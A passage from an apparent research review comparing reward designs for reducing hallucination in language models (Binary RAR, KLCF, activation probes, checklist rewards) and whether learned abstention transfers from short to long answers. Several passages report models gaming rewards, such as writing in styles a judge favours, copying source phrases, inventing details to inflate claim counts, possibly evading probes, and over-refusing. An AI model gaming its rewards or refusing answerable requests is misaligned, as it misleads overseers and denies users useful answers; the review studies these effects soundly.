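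The judge accepts any claim that the passages don't contradict. If the Austen biography mentions an invented prize, it still earns 1 unless one of the eight passages contradicts that claim. The pages were chosen to match an older reply, so they may contain little about claims the trained model adds. However, a scorer that required support would penalise true but obscure facts. With this judge, when the search finds nothing useful, every answer in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group.

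The tests are stricter than the reward. They count a claim as wrong unless the evidence supports it, so an unverifiable claim that the reward did not penalize during training counts as a hallucination in the tests.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other real people, places and things, many of them little-known. The short answers are to questions from PopQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers to everyday requests, with a correction for length. Higher AlpacaEval scores are better.

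| Training | Wrong, % of claims in long answers | Wrong, % of short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Supervised, on the most accurate of eight answers | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, rating of overall quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, share of true claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
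| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Rewarding overall quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so the reward did little to discourage such errors.

On long answers, Binary RAR's lead over rewarding the share of true claims is smaller than the paper's emphasis suggests. On biographies, Binary RAR cut wrong claims from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for the other reward. On the second long-answer test the two nearly tied, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The gap was wider with the smaller Qwen3-4B, at 37.7% against 46.9% over both tests. The team usually trained with Binary RAR for 2,000 steps, but stopped training on the share of true claims after 1,000 because the model's general abilities were slipping.

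The baseline's drop on AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 42.2 is the stronger argument for Binary RAR. But this baseline rewards accuracy alone. It omits the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to prevent such a decline, which they had seen in their own accuracy-only version. The comparison shows that Binary RAR can do without a separate judge of relevance, but it doesn't show that Binary RAR beats their full reward.

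More than a third of the claims in long answers were still wrong after training, as were nearly half of those in biographies. The improvement looks larger in absolute numbers. The average biography went from 8.8 correct and 21.2 wrong claims to 8.6 correct and 5.0 wrong, so 37% of the remaining claims were wrong. The reported rate of 45.8% is presumably higher because it averages the error rates for each person, and the model does worst on people about whom it says little. We can't tell from the nearly unchanged number of correct claims whether the model kept the facts a reader would most want.

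Chen, Asai and colleagues tested which feature of the reward protects answer quality. They turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward by passing any answer in which at least half of the claims had support, and quality still fell. They also asked Binary RAR's judge for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict, and the model learned to write in styles the judge happened to favour. They conclude that the reward must be binary and apply to the answer as a whole. The first test is weak evidence for this conclusion because a pass mark of one half is very lenient. A version of VeriScore that failed any answer with a single unsupported claim would have been a closer match to Binary RAR.

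The KL penalty matters at least as much. The main run for Qwen3-8B used the same KL coefficient β as the run that drifted into short, empty replies, so early stopping may have prevented the same drift in the main run.

### Caution on short questions

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the full reward, so the model also became more cautious on short questions. The Qwen3-8B figures below are either taken from the paper or calculated from its percentages.

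| Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.4 → 18.0 | 71.2 → 26.8 | 8.4 → 55.2 |
| GPQA | 48.8 → 44.2 | 50.0 → 28.3 | 1.2 → 27.5 |

If the model had picked its new abstentions at random, its correct answers would have fallen to about 10% on PopQA and 36% on GPQA. It was clearly abstaining more often on questions it would have got wrong. It had not lost knowledge either, since its accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training when the researchers told it to guess rather than abstain.

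The training prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, not quizzes, but the caution the model learned from them carried over to short factual questions. The test prompt helped by including an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The result doesn't show whether caution learned from quizzes would carry over to biographies.

### A checklist prepared in advance

Binary RAR does not penalise an answer for leaving out a true fact. KLCF, a method by Li and colleagues, penalises omissions directly and does all the searching before reinforcement learning begins. First, the untrained model answers each training question eight times, with enough randomness that the answers vary. A smaller model then extracts the claims, and another checks each one against a copy of Wikipedia.

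Suppose the question is about Austen. Some of the eight answers say that *Pride and Prejudice* appeared in 1813, and one says that she married. Wikipedia supports the first claim, so it goes on the question's checklist unless it is too trivial or duplicates another item. Wikipedia refutes the second. Both claims serve as training examples for a small truthfulness model, which learns to estimate whether a claim is true without looking it up.

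During reinforcement learning, each new answer gets two scores from the checklist. The first is the share of all checklist items that the answer states correctly. The second is the share it gets right among only the items it mentions. A third score is the truthfulness model's average rating of all the claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct format and penalise excessive length.

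Li and colleagues varied the weights of the three scores when training Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki, the long-answer test in *HalluLens*, measures recall against a target of 32 claims.

| Main reward | FActScore, % | LongWiki recall, % | LongWiki precision, % | Win rate on LongFact, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ten examples in the prompt) | 46.8 | 66.1 | 43.5 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.8 | 42.4 | 95.0 |
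| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 61.2 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 94.6 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 36.9 | 72.4 | 36.8 |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the most accurate model, as measured by FActScore, but its answers contained little more than half as many supported facts as the untrained model's, which the judge usually preferred. The checklist alone hardly improved accuracy. Combining the two made the model more accurate and slightly more informative.

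The checklist may contribute less than this suggests. A second set of experiments, which started from a model already trained on another model's reasoning, included a simpler baseline that rewards the FActScore and the number of claims. KLCF did better on LongWiki, with an F1 of 0.651 against 0.610. The two were almost level on LongFact, at 0.692 and 0.685, and the simpler reward did slightly better on a third test, at 0.247 against 0.242. Most of the improvement seems to come from rewarding quantity as well as accuracy, however quantity is measured.

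The choice of starting model also makes KLCF's gains look larger. The 14-billion-parameter model in the table had only been trained to predict text. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 61.1% on FActScore without any training against hallucination, practically the same as the KLCF model's 61.2%. When Li and colleagues applied KLCF to the instruction-tuned version, its score rose to 65.0%. On LongFact, its precision rose from 78.8% to 80.8% and its recall from 41.2% to 68.6%. So for a model that people would actually use, KLCF's main effect was to add true claims, and the share of false ones changed little.

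The reward's clearest advantage is speed. Computing it takes about 2 seconds per answer, compared with nearly 11 for VeriScore when both run in parallel, and requires no searches. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took a one-time 20 hours. The paper calls the reward free of external knowledge, but this preparation uses Wikipedia to select the claims for the checklists and the false examples for training the truthfulness model.

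The checklist can contain only facts that the untrained model produced in one of its eight answers. Li and colleagues intend this because they want the model to state what it already knows, not learn new facts. As a result, only the truthfulness model's estimate counts in favour of a true claim that is not on the checklist.

### Rewards read from the model's activations

If a model has some internal signal of what it knows, a reward could use that signal directly. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built such a reward from probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions that call for long answers.

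Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model with web search, marked the factual claims in Gemma's answers and labelled each as supported or hallucinated. One probe learned from these labels to find the stretches of text that contain claims, and another learned to estimate the chance that a claim is hallucinated.

When that estimate is high, the system interrupts and asks the model, in a separate prompt, to keep, retract or correct the claim. If the claim were that *Emma* carried Austen's name on its title page, the model could retract it by saying that it isn't sure, or correct it by saying that the book appeared anonymously. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, estimate how well a retraction or correction deals with the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for whether the text is readable and on topic. The reinforcement learning, which uses an algorithm related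 to GRPO, therefore rewards the repair of a claim and not the answer that first contained it.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it depends on the probes still running when someone uses the model. In that setting, the model writes 32 possible repairs for each suspect claim, and the system inserts the best one into the answer. For every 100 hallucinated claims in the original model's answers,

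- 10 disappear because the trained model writes more accurately by itself
- 35 disappear because the model grows more careful once it sees repairs in its own text
- 13 disappear because the repairs resolve them

Only the first of these is a change in what the model writes unaided. The untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and with its repairs inserted into the text, so monitoring alone produces a larger reduction than training alone.

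The 10% is still interesting because training didn't reward the model for better first drafts. Practice at repairing claims seems to have also helped the model write them. The improvement didn't come from saying less, since answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training. With repairs inserted, the average fell to 59.1.

The probes caught 56% of the hallucinations in the trained model's answers. Of those, the model corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%, so about two thirds of all hallucinations were either undetected or badly handled.

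Even so, the probes were better than Gemma's own written ratings for choosing repairs. Prasad and colleagues had untrained Gemma write 256 repairs for each hallucination, and selecting among them by probe succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. This fits the earlier evidence that models contain information about their errors that doesn't appear in their output. Using probes also reduced the cost of the reward to about $3,800 for 300 training steps, compared with the researchers' estimate of about $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

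A known danger of training a model against a probe is that the model may learn to produce activations that mislead the probe instead of better text. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, so the trained model can influence the frozen copy only through what it writes. They found no sign of evasion, but caution that longer training might change this. A more immediate weakness is that their evaluation uses the same Gemini set-up that labelled the probes' training data, so a systematic mistake in Gemini's verdicts would affect both the reward and the test, though the researchers audited some verdicts by hand.

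### Another team's test of the two rewards

The results so far come from the people who designed each method. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models as baselines for their own method, using either the share of true claims or Binary RAR as the reward.

That method is supervised training, not reinforcement learning. A model first answers a question with a chain of reasoning. VeriScore checks the claims in each step, and the researchers label the step reliable or unreliable according to the share of its claims that are supported. GPT-5 then edits the final answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps, without adding anything new. The model learns to reproduce the reasoning, the labels and the edited answer, so that it will label its own steps and leave out the doubtful ones. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the editing raised the average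 share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%.

The scores below are F1 scores computed with VeriScore and averaged over five sets of open-ended questions. They are not hallucination rates. The abstention column covers methods that train a model to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

| Model | Untrained | Abstention | Share of true claims | Binary RAR | Labelled reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
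| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards improved Llama-3.1-8B by more than six points but had almost no effect on the two smaller Qwen models. This is hard to reconcile with the original Binary RAR results, which came from the same two Qwen models.

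The difference in metrics doesn't explain the gap between the two results. In the original experiment, training left the average number of correct claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies unchanged and cut the number of wrong ones by three quarters. With a target of 20 correct claims per biography, those averages imply a rise in F1 from about 35 to 51 on a scale of 100. Luo and colleagues measured 39.9 before training with Binary RAR and 40.1 after it. Their training either removed far fewer wrong claims or removed correct ones too.

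Researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings. Binary RAR depends on the KL penalty and on when training stops. GPT-5 also wrote the target answers for the new method, an advantage the two rewards lacked. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the original results, but it gives reason to doubt that they are easy to reproduce. The two rewards scored within about a point of each other on all four models, so the choice between an all-or-nothing reward and one based on the share of true claims mattered less here than the choice of model.

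Labelling the reasoning gives some control over individual claims. Luo and colleagues found that switching labels from unreliable to reliable before the model wrote its final answer made the answer longer, and the reverse switch shortened it. The full method, which for the smaller models adds a round of learning from a larger one, shortened Qwen3-8B's final answers by 63% but its reasoning by only 12%. Its F1 score on biographies, which missing facts lower, still rose from 39.9 to 49.6.

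Training with the abstention methods lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 65.6 to 30.2, and Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to outright refusals.

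## Does caution learned on short answers carry over to long ones?

Rewards for short answers would be far more useful if the caution they teach carried over to long answers, because nobody would have to check biographies claim by claim during training. In the paper that described the research gap, Wang and colleagues trained two small reasoning models and reported that caution "trained on short-form data, successfully generalizes to more complex long-form scenarios".

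### A mixture of short and long questions

The models were Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi. Wang and colleagues trained both on three kinds of questions.

- The short questions came from TriviaQA and from collections of maths problems. A quarter of the maths problems had no answer.
- For long questions with a document, the team selected 2,000 web texts of 32,000 to 80,000 characters. A language model wrote a question about each, such as a request for a summary or for the effects of some event.
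- For long questions without a document, the team picked TriviaQA questions that MiMo got right in some of eight attempts but not all. A language model turned each into an open-ended request. In the example it was given to follow, "Who won the 2008 Men's Singles Final at Wimbledon?" becomes a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname, "The King of Clay". The judge model could see TriviaQA's search results, but the model in training could not.

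Short answers received the same rewards as in the earlier GRPO example: 1 if correct, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 if wrong. A reply in the wrong format received −0.2. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 10%.

The reward for long answers was all-or-nothing and required every claim to be supported. Answers lost 0.2 for faults such as garbled or repetitive text. A separate deduction for thin content was 0.2 for a bare answer, 0.1 for one with some extra detail, and zero for a rich one.

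The deduction for thin content is too small to offset the pressure towards brevity. A detailed answer earns more on average than a bare one only if the extra detail lowers the chance of a flawless answer by less than 20 percentage points. In the earlier example, where each claim is 95% likely to be true, going from five claims to twenty lowers that chance by 41 points.

The same reward also appears to favour refusing. The judge's instructions say disclaimers need no support, so answering "I don't know" to a request for a biography should pass the factual check. Even after the full deduction for thin content, that answer would score 0.8. A detailed biography scores higher on average only if the model has at least an 80% chance of getting every claim right. The reward for long answers thus encourages refusal much more strongly than the reward for short ones.

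### Fewer errors and fewer claims

The table compares each model before and after training with a reward that did not depend on the chain of reasoning. The FActScore and LongFact tests used 100 questions each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims by web search.

| Test | MiMo-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, % correct | 36.5 → 43.3 | 33.7 → 41.2 |
| TriviaQA, % wrong | 61.5 → 26.9 | 65.9 → 18.8 |
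| SimpleQA, % correct | 1.9 → 1.9 | 2.7 → 0.7 |
| SimpleQA, % wrong | 51.1 → 12.4 | 70.6 → 5.0 |
| FActScore, % of answers with no false claim | 1.0 → 21.2 | 5.0 → 44.0 |
| FActScore, % of claims correct | 19.1 → 32.7 | 28.7 → 52.2 |
| FActScore, claims per answer | 19.7 → 9.6 | 16.6 → 5.2 |
| LongFact, % of answers with no false claim | 32.0 → 43.0 | 38.0 → 74.7 |
| LongFact, % of claims correct | 84.7 → 90.5 | 89.9 → 96.2 |
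| LongFact, claims per answer | 23.3 → 15.9 | 22.6 → 11.2 |

Qwen attempted 73% of SimpleQA questions before training and under 6% afterwards, when it got 12% of its attempts right. That is roughly what a threshold of 10% should produce in a model that knows so few of the answers. Correct answers rose only on TriviaQA, whose training questions the team had used.

Wang and colleagues conclude that teaching a model to refuse does not harm its performance on other tasks, but their results on AIME, a mathematics competition, are mixed. MiMo's score on the 2024 problems rose from 49.2% to 66.6%, while Qwen's fell from 62.5% to 55.0%. They suspect Qwen's score fell because their training data was of lower quality than the data used to train the original model.

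The figures imply that Qwen's biographies went from about 4.8 true and 11.8 false claims each to 2.7 true and 2.5 false. Qwen dropped nearly four fifths of the false claims, but also over two fifths of the true ones.

### How much of the gain comes from refusals

The FActScore figures for whole answers need correcting because Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims, such as a refusal, as correct. They checked by hand and found that the trained Qwen models declined about 30% of the FActScore questions and the MiMo models about 20%.

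If every refusal counted as correct, refusals would account for about 30 of Qwen's 44 points, and about 14 of the 70 biographies it wrote, or one in five, would be free of errors. Before training, the figure was at most one in twenty. For MiMo, refusals could account for almost all of the rise from 1.0% to 21.2%. But the refusal rates are approximate. Another version of MiMo, trained with summaries of its reasoning, got 10.0% of FActScore answers fully right, which would be impossible if it declined 20% of the questions and every refusal counted as correct.

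Refusals also affect the share of correct claims, though less directly. Suppose Qwen had previously got nothing right about the 30% of people it now declined to write about, and that all its earlier biographies were equally long. Leaving those people out would raise the share of correct claims from 28.7% to 41%. The actual share was 52.2%, so Qwen must also have become more accurate in the biographies it still wrote. These averaged about 7.4 claims, less than half the earlier length.

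The trained models were more cautious in long answers: they declined more questions and chose their claims more carefully. But the experiment can't show that they learned this caution from short answers, because the same training included long ones. The long-answer reward penalised false claims directly and probably gave refusals high scores. Separating the two influences would require a model trained only on the short questions, and the team reports none.

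A later paper by the same group, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used no short-answer training data and penalised answers that were too short. Almost none of the closed-book biographies were flawless under any of the rewards tried. That fits the view that refusals produced much of the earlier 44%, but it doesn't settle the question because the training questions and other conditions also changed.

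### Refusing only when invited

An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that caution carries over easily. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

GRPO may explain this, since it can't teach abstention on prompts where the model never abstains to begin with. Only the half of the prompts that invited abstention would then teach the model to abstain.

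Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's message. This is practical advice for a chatbot, but it weakens their claim about generalisation. If the caution doesn't carry over to a similar question without the instruction, we have little reason to expect it in a biography. If the FActScore prompts invited refusals, the 30% may depend on that invitation. If they did not, the refusals more likely came from the long-answer training, because the model's habit of declining unanswerable questions disappeared without the instruction. The experiment did not test whether a model must be invited to leave a doubtful claim out of an answer.

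On TriviaQA, MiMo's error rate dropped steeply within the first 40 of 140 training steps, while its accuracy barely rose. Accuracy rose steadily only after the error rate had levelled off. Wang and colleagues infer that a model learns to stop giving wrong answers before it learns to give right ones. Learning to decline can remove errors on thousands of questions at once, whereas each new correct answer may need a different fact or line of reasoning.

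Refusals also improved much more than accuracy when Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1, although both rose together. A team that stopped training early would therefore get a model that had learned mostly to decline. Training for longer would not help in the collapses that Gao and colleagues call an "abstention trap".

### Supervising the reasoning and restoring the detail

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the reward should cover the chain of reasoning that precedes an answer. In one version, the judge checked every claim in the reasoning, and in another it ignored the reasoning. In a third, the model wrote a short summary of its reasoning for the judge to check.

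Checking everything took a lot of computation. It improved results on FACTS Grounding, where the answer has to follow a document, but worsened them on LongFact. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have counted tentative steps as false claims even when the model later corrected them. They adopted the summaries as a compromise, but the benefit depended on the model. Without summaries, Qwen's biographies contained an average of 5.2 claims, of which 52.2% were correct. With them, the average rose to 8.0 claims and the share correct to 75.7%, or about six true claims per biography, which is more than before training. For MiMo, the summaries lowered the share of correct claims from 32.7% to 27.2%.

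The team tried two other ways to keep answers from shrinking, in place of the deduction for thin content. One gave a bonus when a judge found the new answer more informative than the untrained model's, but this did not noticeably increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues think the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the untrained model's long ones contained so many errors, even though the judge was supposed to ignore accuracy.

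The other used the ratio of the number of claims in the new answer to the number in the untrained model's answer. This did make answers longer late in training, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the three methods on FACTS Grounding, LongFact and FActScore. The ratio includes false claims as well as true ones, so a model can raise it by inventing details.

They also replaced the all-or-nothing check with the share of supported claims. This made individual claims slightly more accurate but helped whole answers less. The choice of judge seemed to matter more, since early runs judged by Gemini Flash gave worse results than runs judged by the stricter GPT-OSS-120B.

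### Training on one length and testing on the other

A cleaner test would train a model on answers of one length and test it on the other. We found no experiment that trains a model with a reward for short answers and abstentions and then counts the true and false claims in its long answers, but several related experiments test part of the question.

The closest study concerns intrinsic hallucination. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 short questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. Some passages contradicted common knowledge, so the model had to follow the text instead of its memory. Plain GRPO with a reward for matching the reference answer raised a Llama model's average accuracy on short tasks from 51.9% to 66.6%, but the quality of its answers on long tasks, as rated by GPT-4o, fell from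 64.3 to 23.5. The model had learned to copy phrases from the passage instead of writing full answers. Copying also made the automatic faithfulness check meaningless, because the passage always supports a phrase copied from it.

Other kinds of training on short answers did less damage but did little to improve long ones. In the table, the short score is the percentage of exact matches on questions whose passages contain counterfactual statements. The long score is the percentage of answers in which the passage supports every statement, averaged over three tasks: summarising, simplifying a text and answering questions at length.

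| Training | Llama-3-8B, short | Llama-3-8B, long | Qwen2.5-7B, short | Qwen2.5-7B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 66.6 | 52.5 | 60.8 |
| Supervised, short answers | 65.1 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| Preference training, short answers | 66.3 | 67.5 | 64.5 | 58.8 |
| CANOE | 73.5 | 74.6 | 67.6 | 74.6 |

Si and colleagues' method, CANOE, uses the same short questions but also rewards a longer answer. The model first answers in full sentences and then in a few words. To score the full sentences, the system substitutes them for the original passage and checks whether the model can still find the correct short answer. Training this way improved long answers on both models, so data with short reference answers can be enough if the reward also covers the long text. However, the "long" answers in training could still be very brief, such as "Super Mario originated from Japan."

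CANOE has no reward for abstaining, and its tests supply the facts, so its results are little evidence of how a model would handle facts it is unsure of when writing a biography from memory. They do reveal a problem for any test of this, since a model trained on short answers may write less only because it has learned a terse style, and fewer false claims would then be weak evidence of caution.

Research on detecting hallucinations suggests a different obstacle. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a Llama model's activations to spot invented names, dates and other details. They trained some probes on short TriviaQA answers and others on long LongFact answers, then tested each probe on both types of answer. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen false detail higher than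 a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give 0.5.

Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and more short training examples did not close the gap. On short answers, probes trained on long ones were less than 0.05 behind those trained on short ones. The paper's main linear probe for this model, trained on both kinds of answer, scored 0.85 on LongFact. If the probes trained on long answers did about as well, those trained on short answers scored around 0.75. That is well above guessing, but no better than the 0.76 from using only the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

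Short and long answers therefore seem to share part of the signal that separates true from false, while another part is specific to long answers. A model that learned to abstain on trivia might rely on a similar signal and miss many doubtful claims in a biography. But training changes the model itself, while a probe only reads its activations, so the model's behaviour could transfer better or worse than a probe does.

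*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer from long answers to short ones. It used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3-8B to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. The reward was highest when the scores matched a fact-checker's ratings, and it penalized confident errors severely. The study then had the model give confidence scores for short answers from TriviaQA, which was not in its training data.

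| Method | AUC on TriviaQA, % |
|---|---|
| Untrained model's stated confidence | 50.0 |
| Supervised training on long answers | 56.3 |
| GRPO on long answers | 69.2 |
| Preference training on long answers | 71.2 |
| Agreement among repeated answers, no training | 73.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA itself | 85.9 |

Training on long answers clearly helped the model tell its right short answers from its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues call the result close to that of the method trained on TriviaQA, but a gap of about 15 points remains. The TriviaQA training used 174,000 examples twice, while the long-answer training used about 5,600 once, so the difference in length doesn't fully explain the gap. Reporting low confidence is also easier than acting on it, since the model can still state the doubtful claim.

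Binary RAR provides behavioural evidence in the same direction: Chen and colleagues trained on everyday chatbot prompts and found many more abstentions on short questions that invited them. Studies that train on short answers usually test on other short answers. Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on TriviaQA and NQ. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports training models on TriviaQA and testing them on three other English question sets and on questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. With GRPO, the models' improved knowledge of their own limits carried over to some of these languages. Neither project tested its models on writing biographies.

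*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes a test that would suit this purpose. The test asks five short questions, each with a reference answer, and then one long question that covers the same five facts. A grader checks the long answer against the same five references. For Austen, the short questions might ask when she was born, where she died and whether her name appeared on the title page of *Emma*, and the long question would ask for all of this at once.

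A team could train a model only on other short questions, with a reward for abstaining, and compare its short and long answers fact by fact. If the model declined the question about the title page but stated in the long answer that *Emma* carried Austen's name, its caution would not have carried over. If it left out that claim and kept the facts it had answered correctly in the short questions, the caution would have carried over. If it also dropped some of those facts, it would have become terser and might not have become more careful.

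## What long answers leave out when errors are penalised

Suppose training stops a model from inventing prizes for Jane Austen, but the model also stops naming her novels. Its biography of her then contains fewer errors but is less useful. Counting true claims can fail to reveal this loss, because the name of Austen's printer counts as much as the title of *Emma*. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues therefore gave each question a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. They used the checklists to reward answers during training and to evaluate answers in tests.

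### Five rewards and a checklist

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a list of required and optional points for every question, and a third model merged the drafts into one list of at most 25 points. An answer scores 0.8 for covering all the required points, or a proportional share for covering some of them. Optional points can add up to 0.2 more, but only if the answer covers every required point. An answer with eight of ten required points therefore scores 0.64, however many optional points it covers.

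Call this coverage score *C*. Let *G* be 1 if a judge model finds support for every factual sentence in an answer, and 0 otherwise. Let *F* be the number of supported sentences, and let *B* be 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. The five rewards are

- support only: *G*
- support, detail and relevance: *G* + 0.1 log(1 + *F*) + 0.1*B*
- support and checklist: 0.5*G* + 0.5*C*
- full mixture: 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*B*
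- checklist only: *C*

The reward for support, detail and relevance adapts Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, replacing the share of supported claims with the all-or-nothing *G*.

Wang and colleagues used each reward to train Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document, and the rest were ordinary chatbot requests. The main tests were FACTS Grounding, LongFact and two versions of the FActScore biographies, one with the person's Wikipedia article supplied and one closed-book. The other two tests were CL-bench, which uses checklists to grade how well a model learns from material in its prompt, and a creative-writing test, in which GPT-4.1 compares the model's text with a fixed rival's.

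The table shows the results for Qwen, as percentages except for the number of claims. The first three columns are averages over the four main tests.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Support, detail, relevance | 30.8 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
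| Support and checklist | 25.8 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| Full mixture | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 |
| Checklist only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 15.9 | 37.6 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but coverage fell by about a quarter. The support-only reward also halved the win rate in creative writing, where few sentences need factual support, so the model seems to have learned to say less even on tasks where this brings no benefit. Rewarding the checklist alone had the opposite effects. The full mixture improved on the untrained model in every column, though support rose far less than with the support-only reward.

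Coverage here includes points made in answers that also contain errors. According to the paper, its main coverage figures count only fully supported answers, but if so, the checklist-only model could not score above 9.7%. Training and testing also used the same kind of checklist, so some of the gain may come from practice with such checklists. The creative writing test is a more independent check because GPT-4.1 chose the winners without a checklist, and the checklist-only model did best there too.

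The DeepSeek model lost much less support when the checklist was added. Before training, 20.6% of its answers were fully supported and coverage was 36.4%. The two rewards without a checklist raised support to about 50% but cut coverage to between 16% and 22%. Combining the support and checklist rewards gave 49.9% support and 45.7% coverage. Wang and colleagues prefer the full mixture because it was the only reward to improve support, CL-bench and creative writing on both models. For DeepSeek, this preference rests on small differences, since its creative-writing win rate rose only from 4.6% to 5.8% after training. The DeepSeek figures are also inconsistent, as the paper gives 38.2% support for the full mixture but its results for the separate tests average about 45%.

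### Biographies from memory

The averages do not show the large difference between answers based on a document and answers from memory. These figures for Qwen are averages of the two judges' scores for each test.

| Test | Fully supported: untrained / support only / full mixture | Coverage: untrained / support only / full mixture |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 43.7 / 81.3 / 58.0 | 60.3 / 42.9 / 75.5 |
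| LongFact | 17.3 / 32.8 / 21.9 | 25.5 / 26.6 / 32.9 |
| Biographies, article supplied | 14.7 / 50.2 / 29.3 | 59.2 / 60.6 / 87.5 |
| Biographies, closed-book | 9.8 / 0.6 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 3.7 / 3.9 |

When Qwen had the Wikipedia article, the support-only reward more than tripled the share of fully supported biographies, with no loss of coverage. But when it wrote from memory, almost every biography contained an unsupported sentence under every reward, and coverage fell sharply.

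The closed-book collapse accounts for about 70% of the fall in average coverage under the support-only reward. Penalising errors can't be the main cause, because coverage fell just as far under the checklist-only reward, which doesn't penalise errors. On the other three tests, the support-only reward lowered average coverage only from 48% to 43%. That loss is uncertain, since Gemini's scores show a 10-point drop and those of the other judge, GPT-OSS-120B, show none.

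Wang and colleagues attribute the closed-book results to the models' limited knowledge of the people in the test. This can explain why few biographies were flawless, particularly as the judge counted any factual sentence that the Wikipedia article didn't support as an error. It doesn't explain why coverage fell from 39% to 4%, since the untrained Qwen model evidently had enough knowledge to cover more. The trained models also still made claims, averaging 8 per closed-book biography with the support-only reward and 29 with the checklist-only reward. Training may have damaged recall, or the untrained Qwen model may have been tested under different conditions, since it covered 39% of the points while the untrained DeepSeek model, which is twice as large, covered only 5%.

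DeepSeek came closest to writing error-free closed-book biographies when trained with the reward for support, detail and relevance. GPT-OSS-120B rated 41.4% of them fully supported and Gemini rated 15.6% fully supported, but they averaged only three to five claims and covered at most 5% of the checklist.

The training may have included too little recall practice with a reliable check on the answers. For prompts without a document, the judge had only its own knowledge to rely on, so it could easily have missed invented details. In the experiments that reduced false claims in closed-book biographies, the judge checked answers against web pages. A reward for long answers can therefore reduce intrinsic hallucination while leaving extrinsic hallucination almost unchanged.

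### Why Binary RAR kept its answers useful

Chen and colleagues also used an all-or-nothing reward, Binary RAR, but concluded that it preserved a model's usefulness. After they trained Qwen3-4B with it, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 41.7 to 43.0, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, stayed at 12.5. Wang and colleagues trained the same model with their support-only reward, and its creative-writing win rate halved, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement.

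One difference is that Binary RAR fails an answer only if a retrieved passage contradicts it, while Wang and colleagues' reward fails any factual sentence that a supplied document doesn't support. The stricter rule gives the model more reason to leave out true details that the sources don't mention. But a lenient rule isn't enough to keep answers useful. AlpacaEval scores still fell when Chen and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that the retrieved passages didn't contradict.

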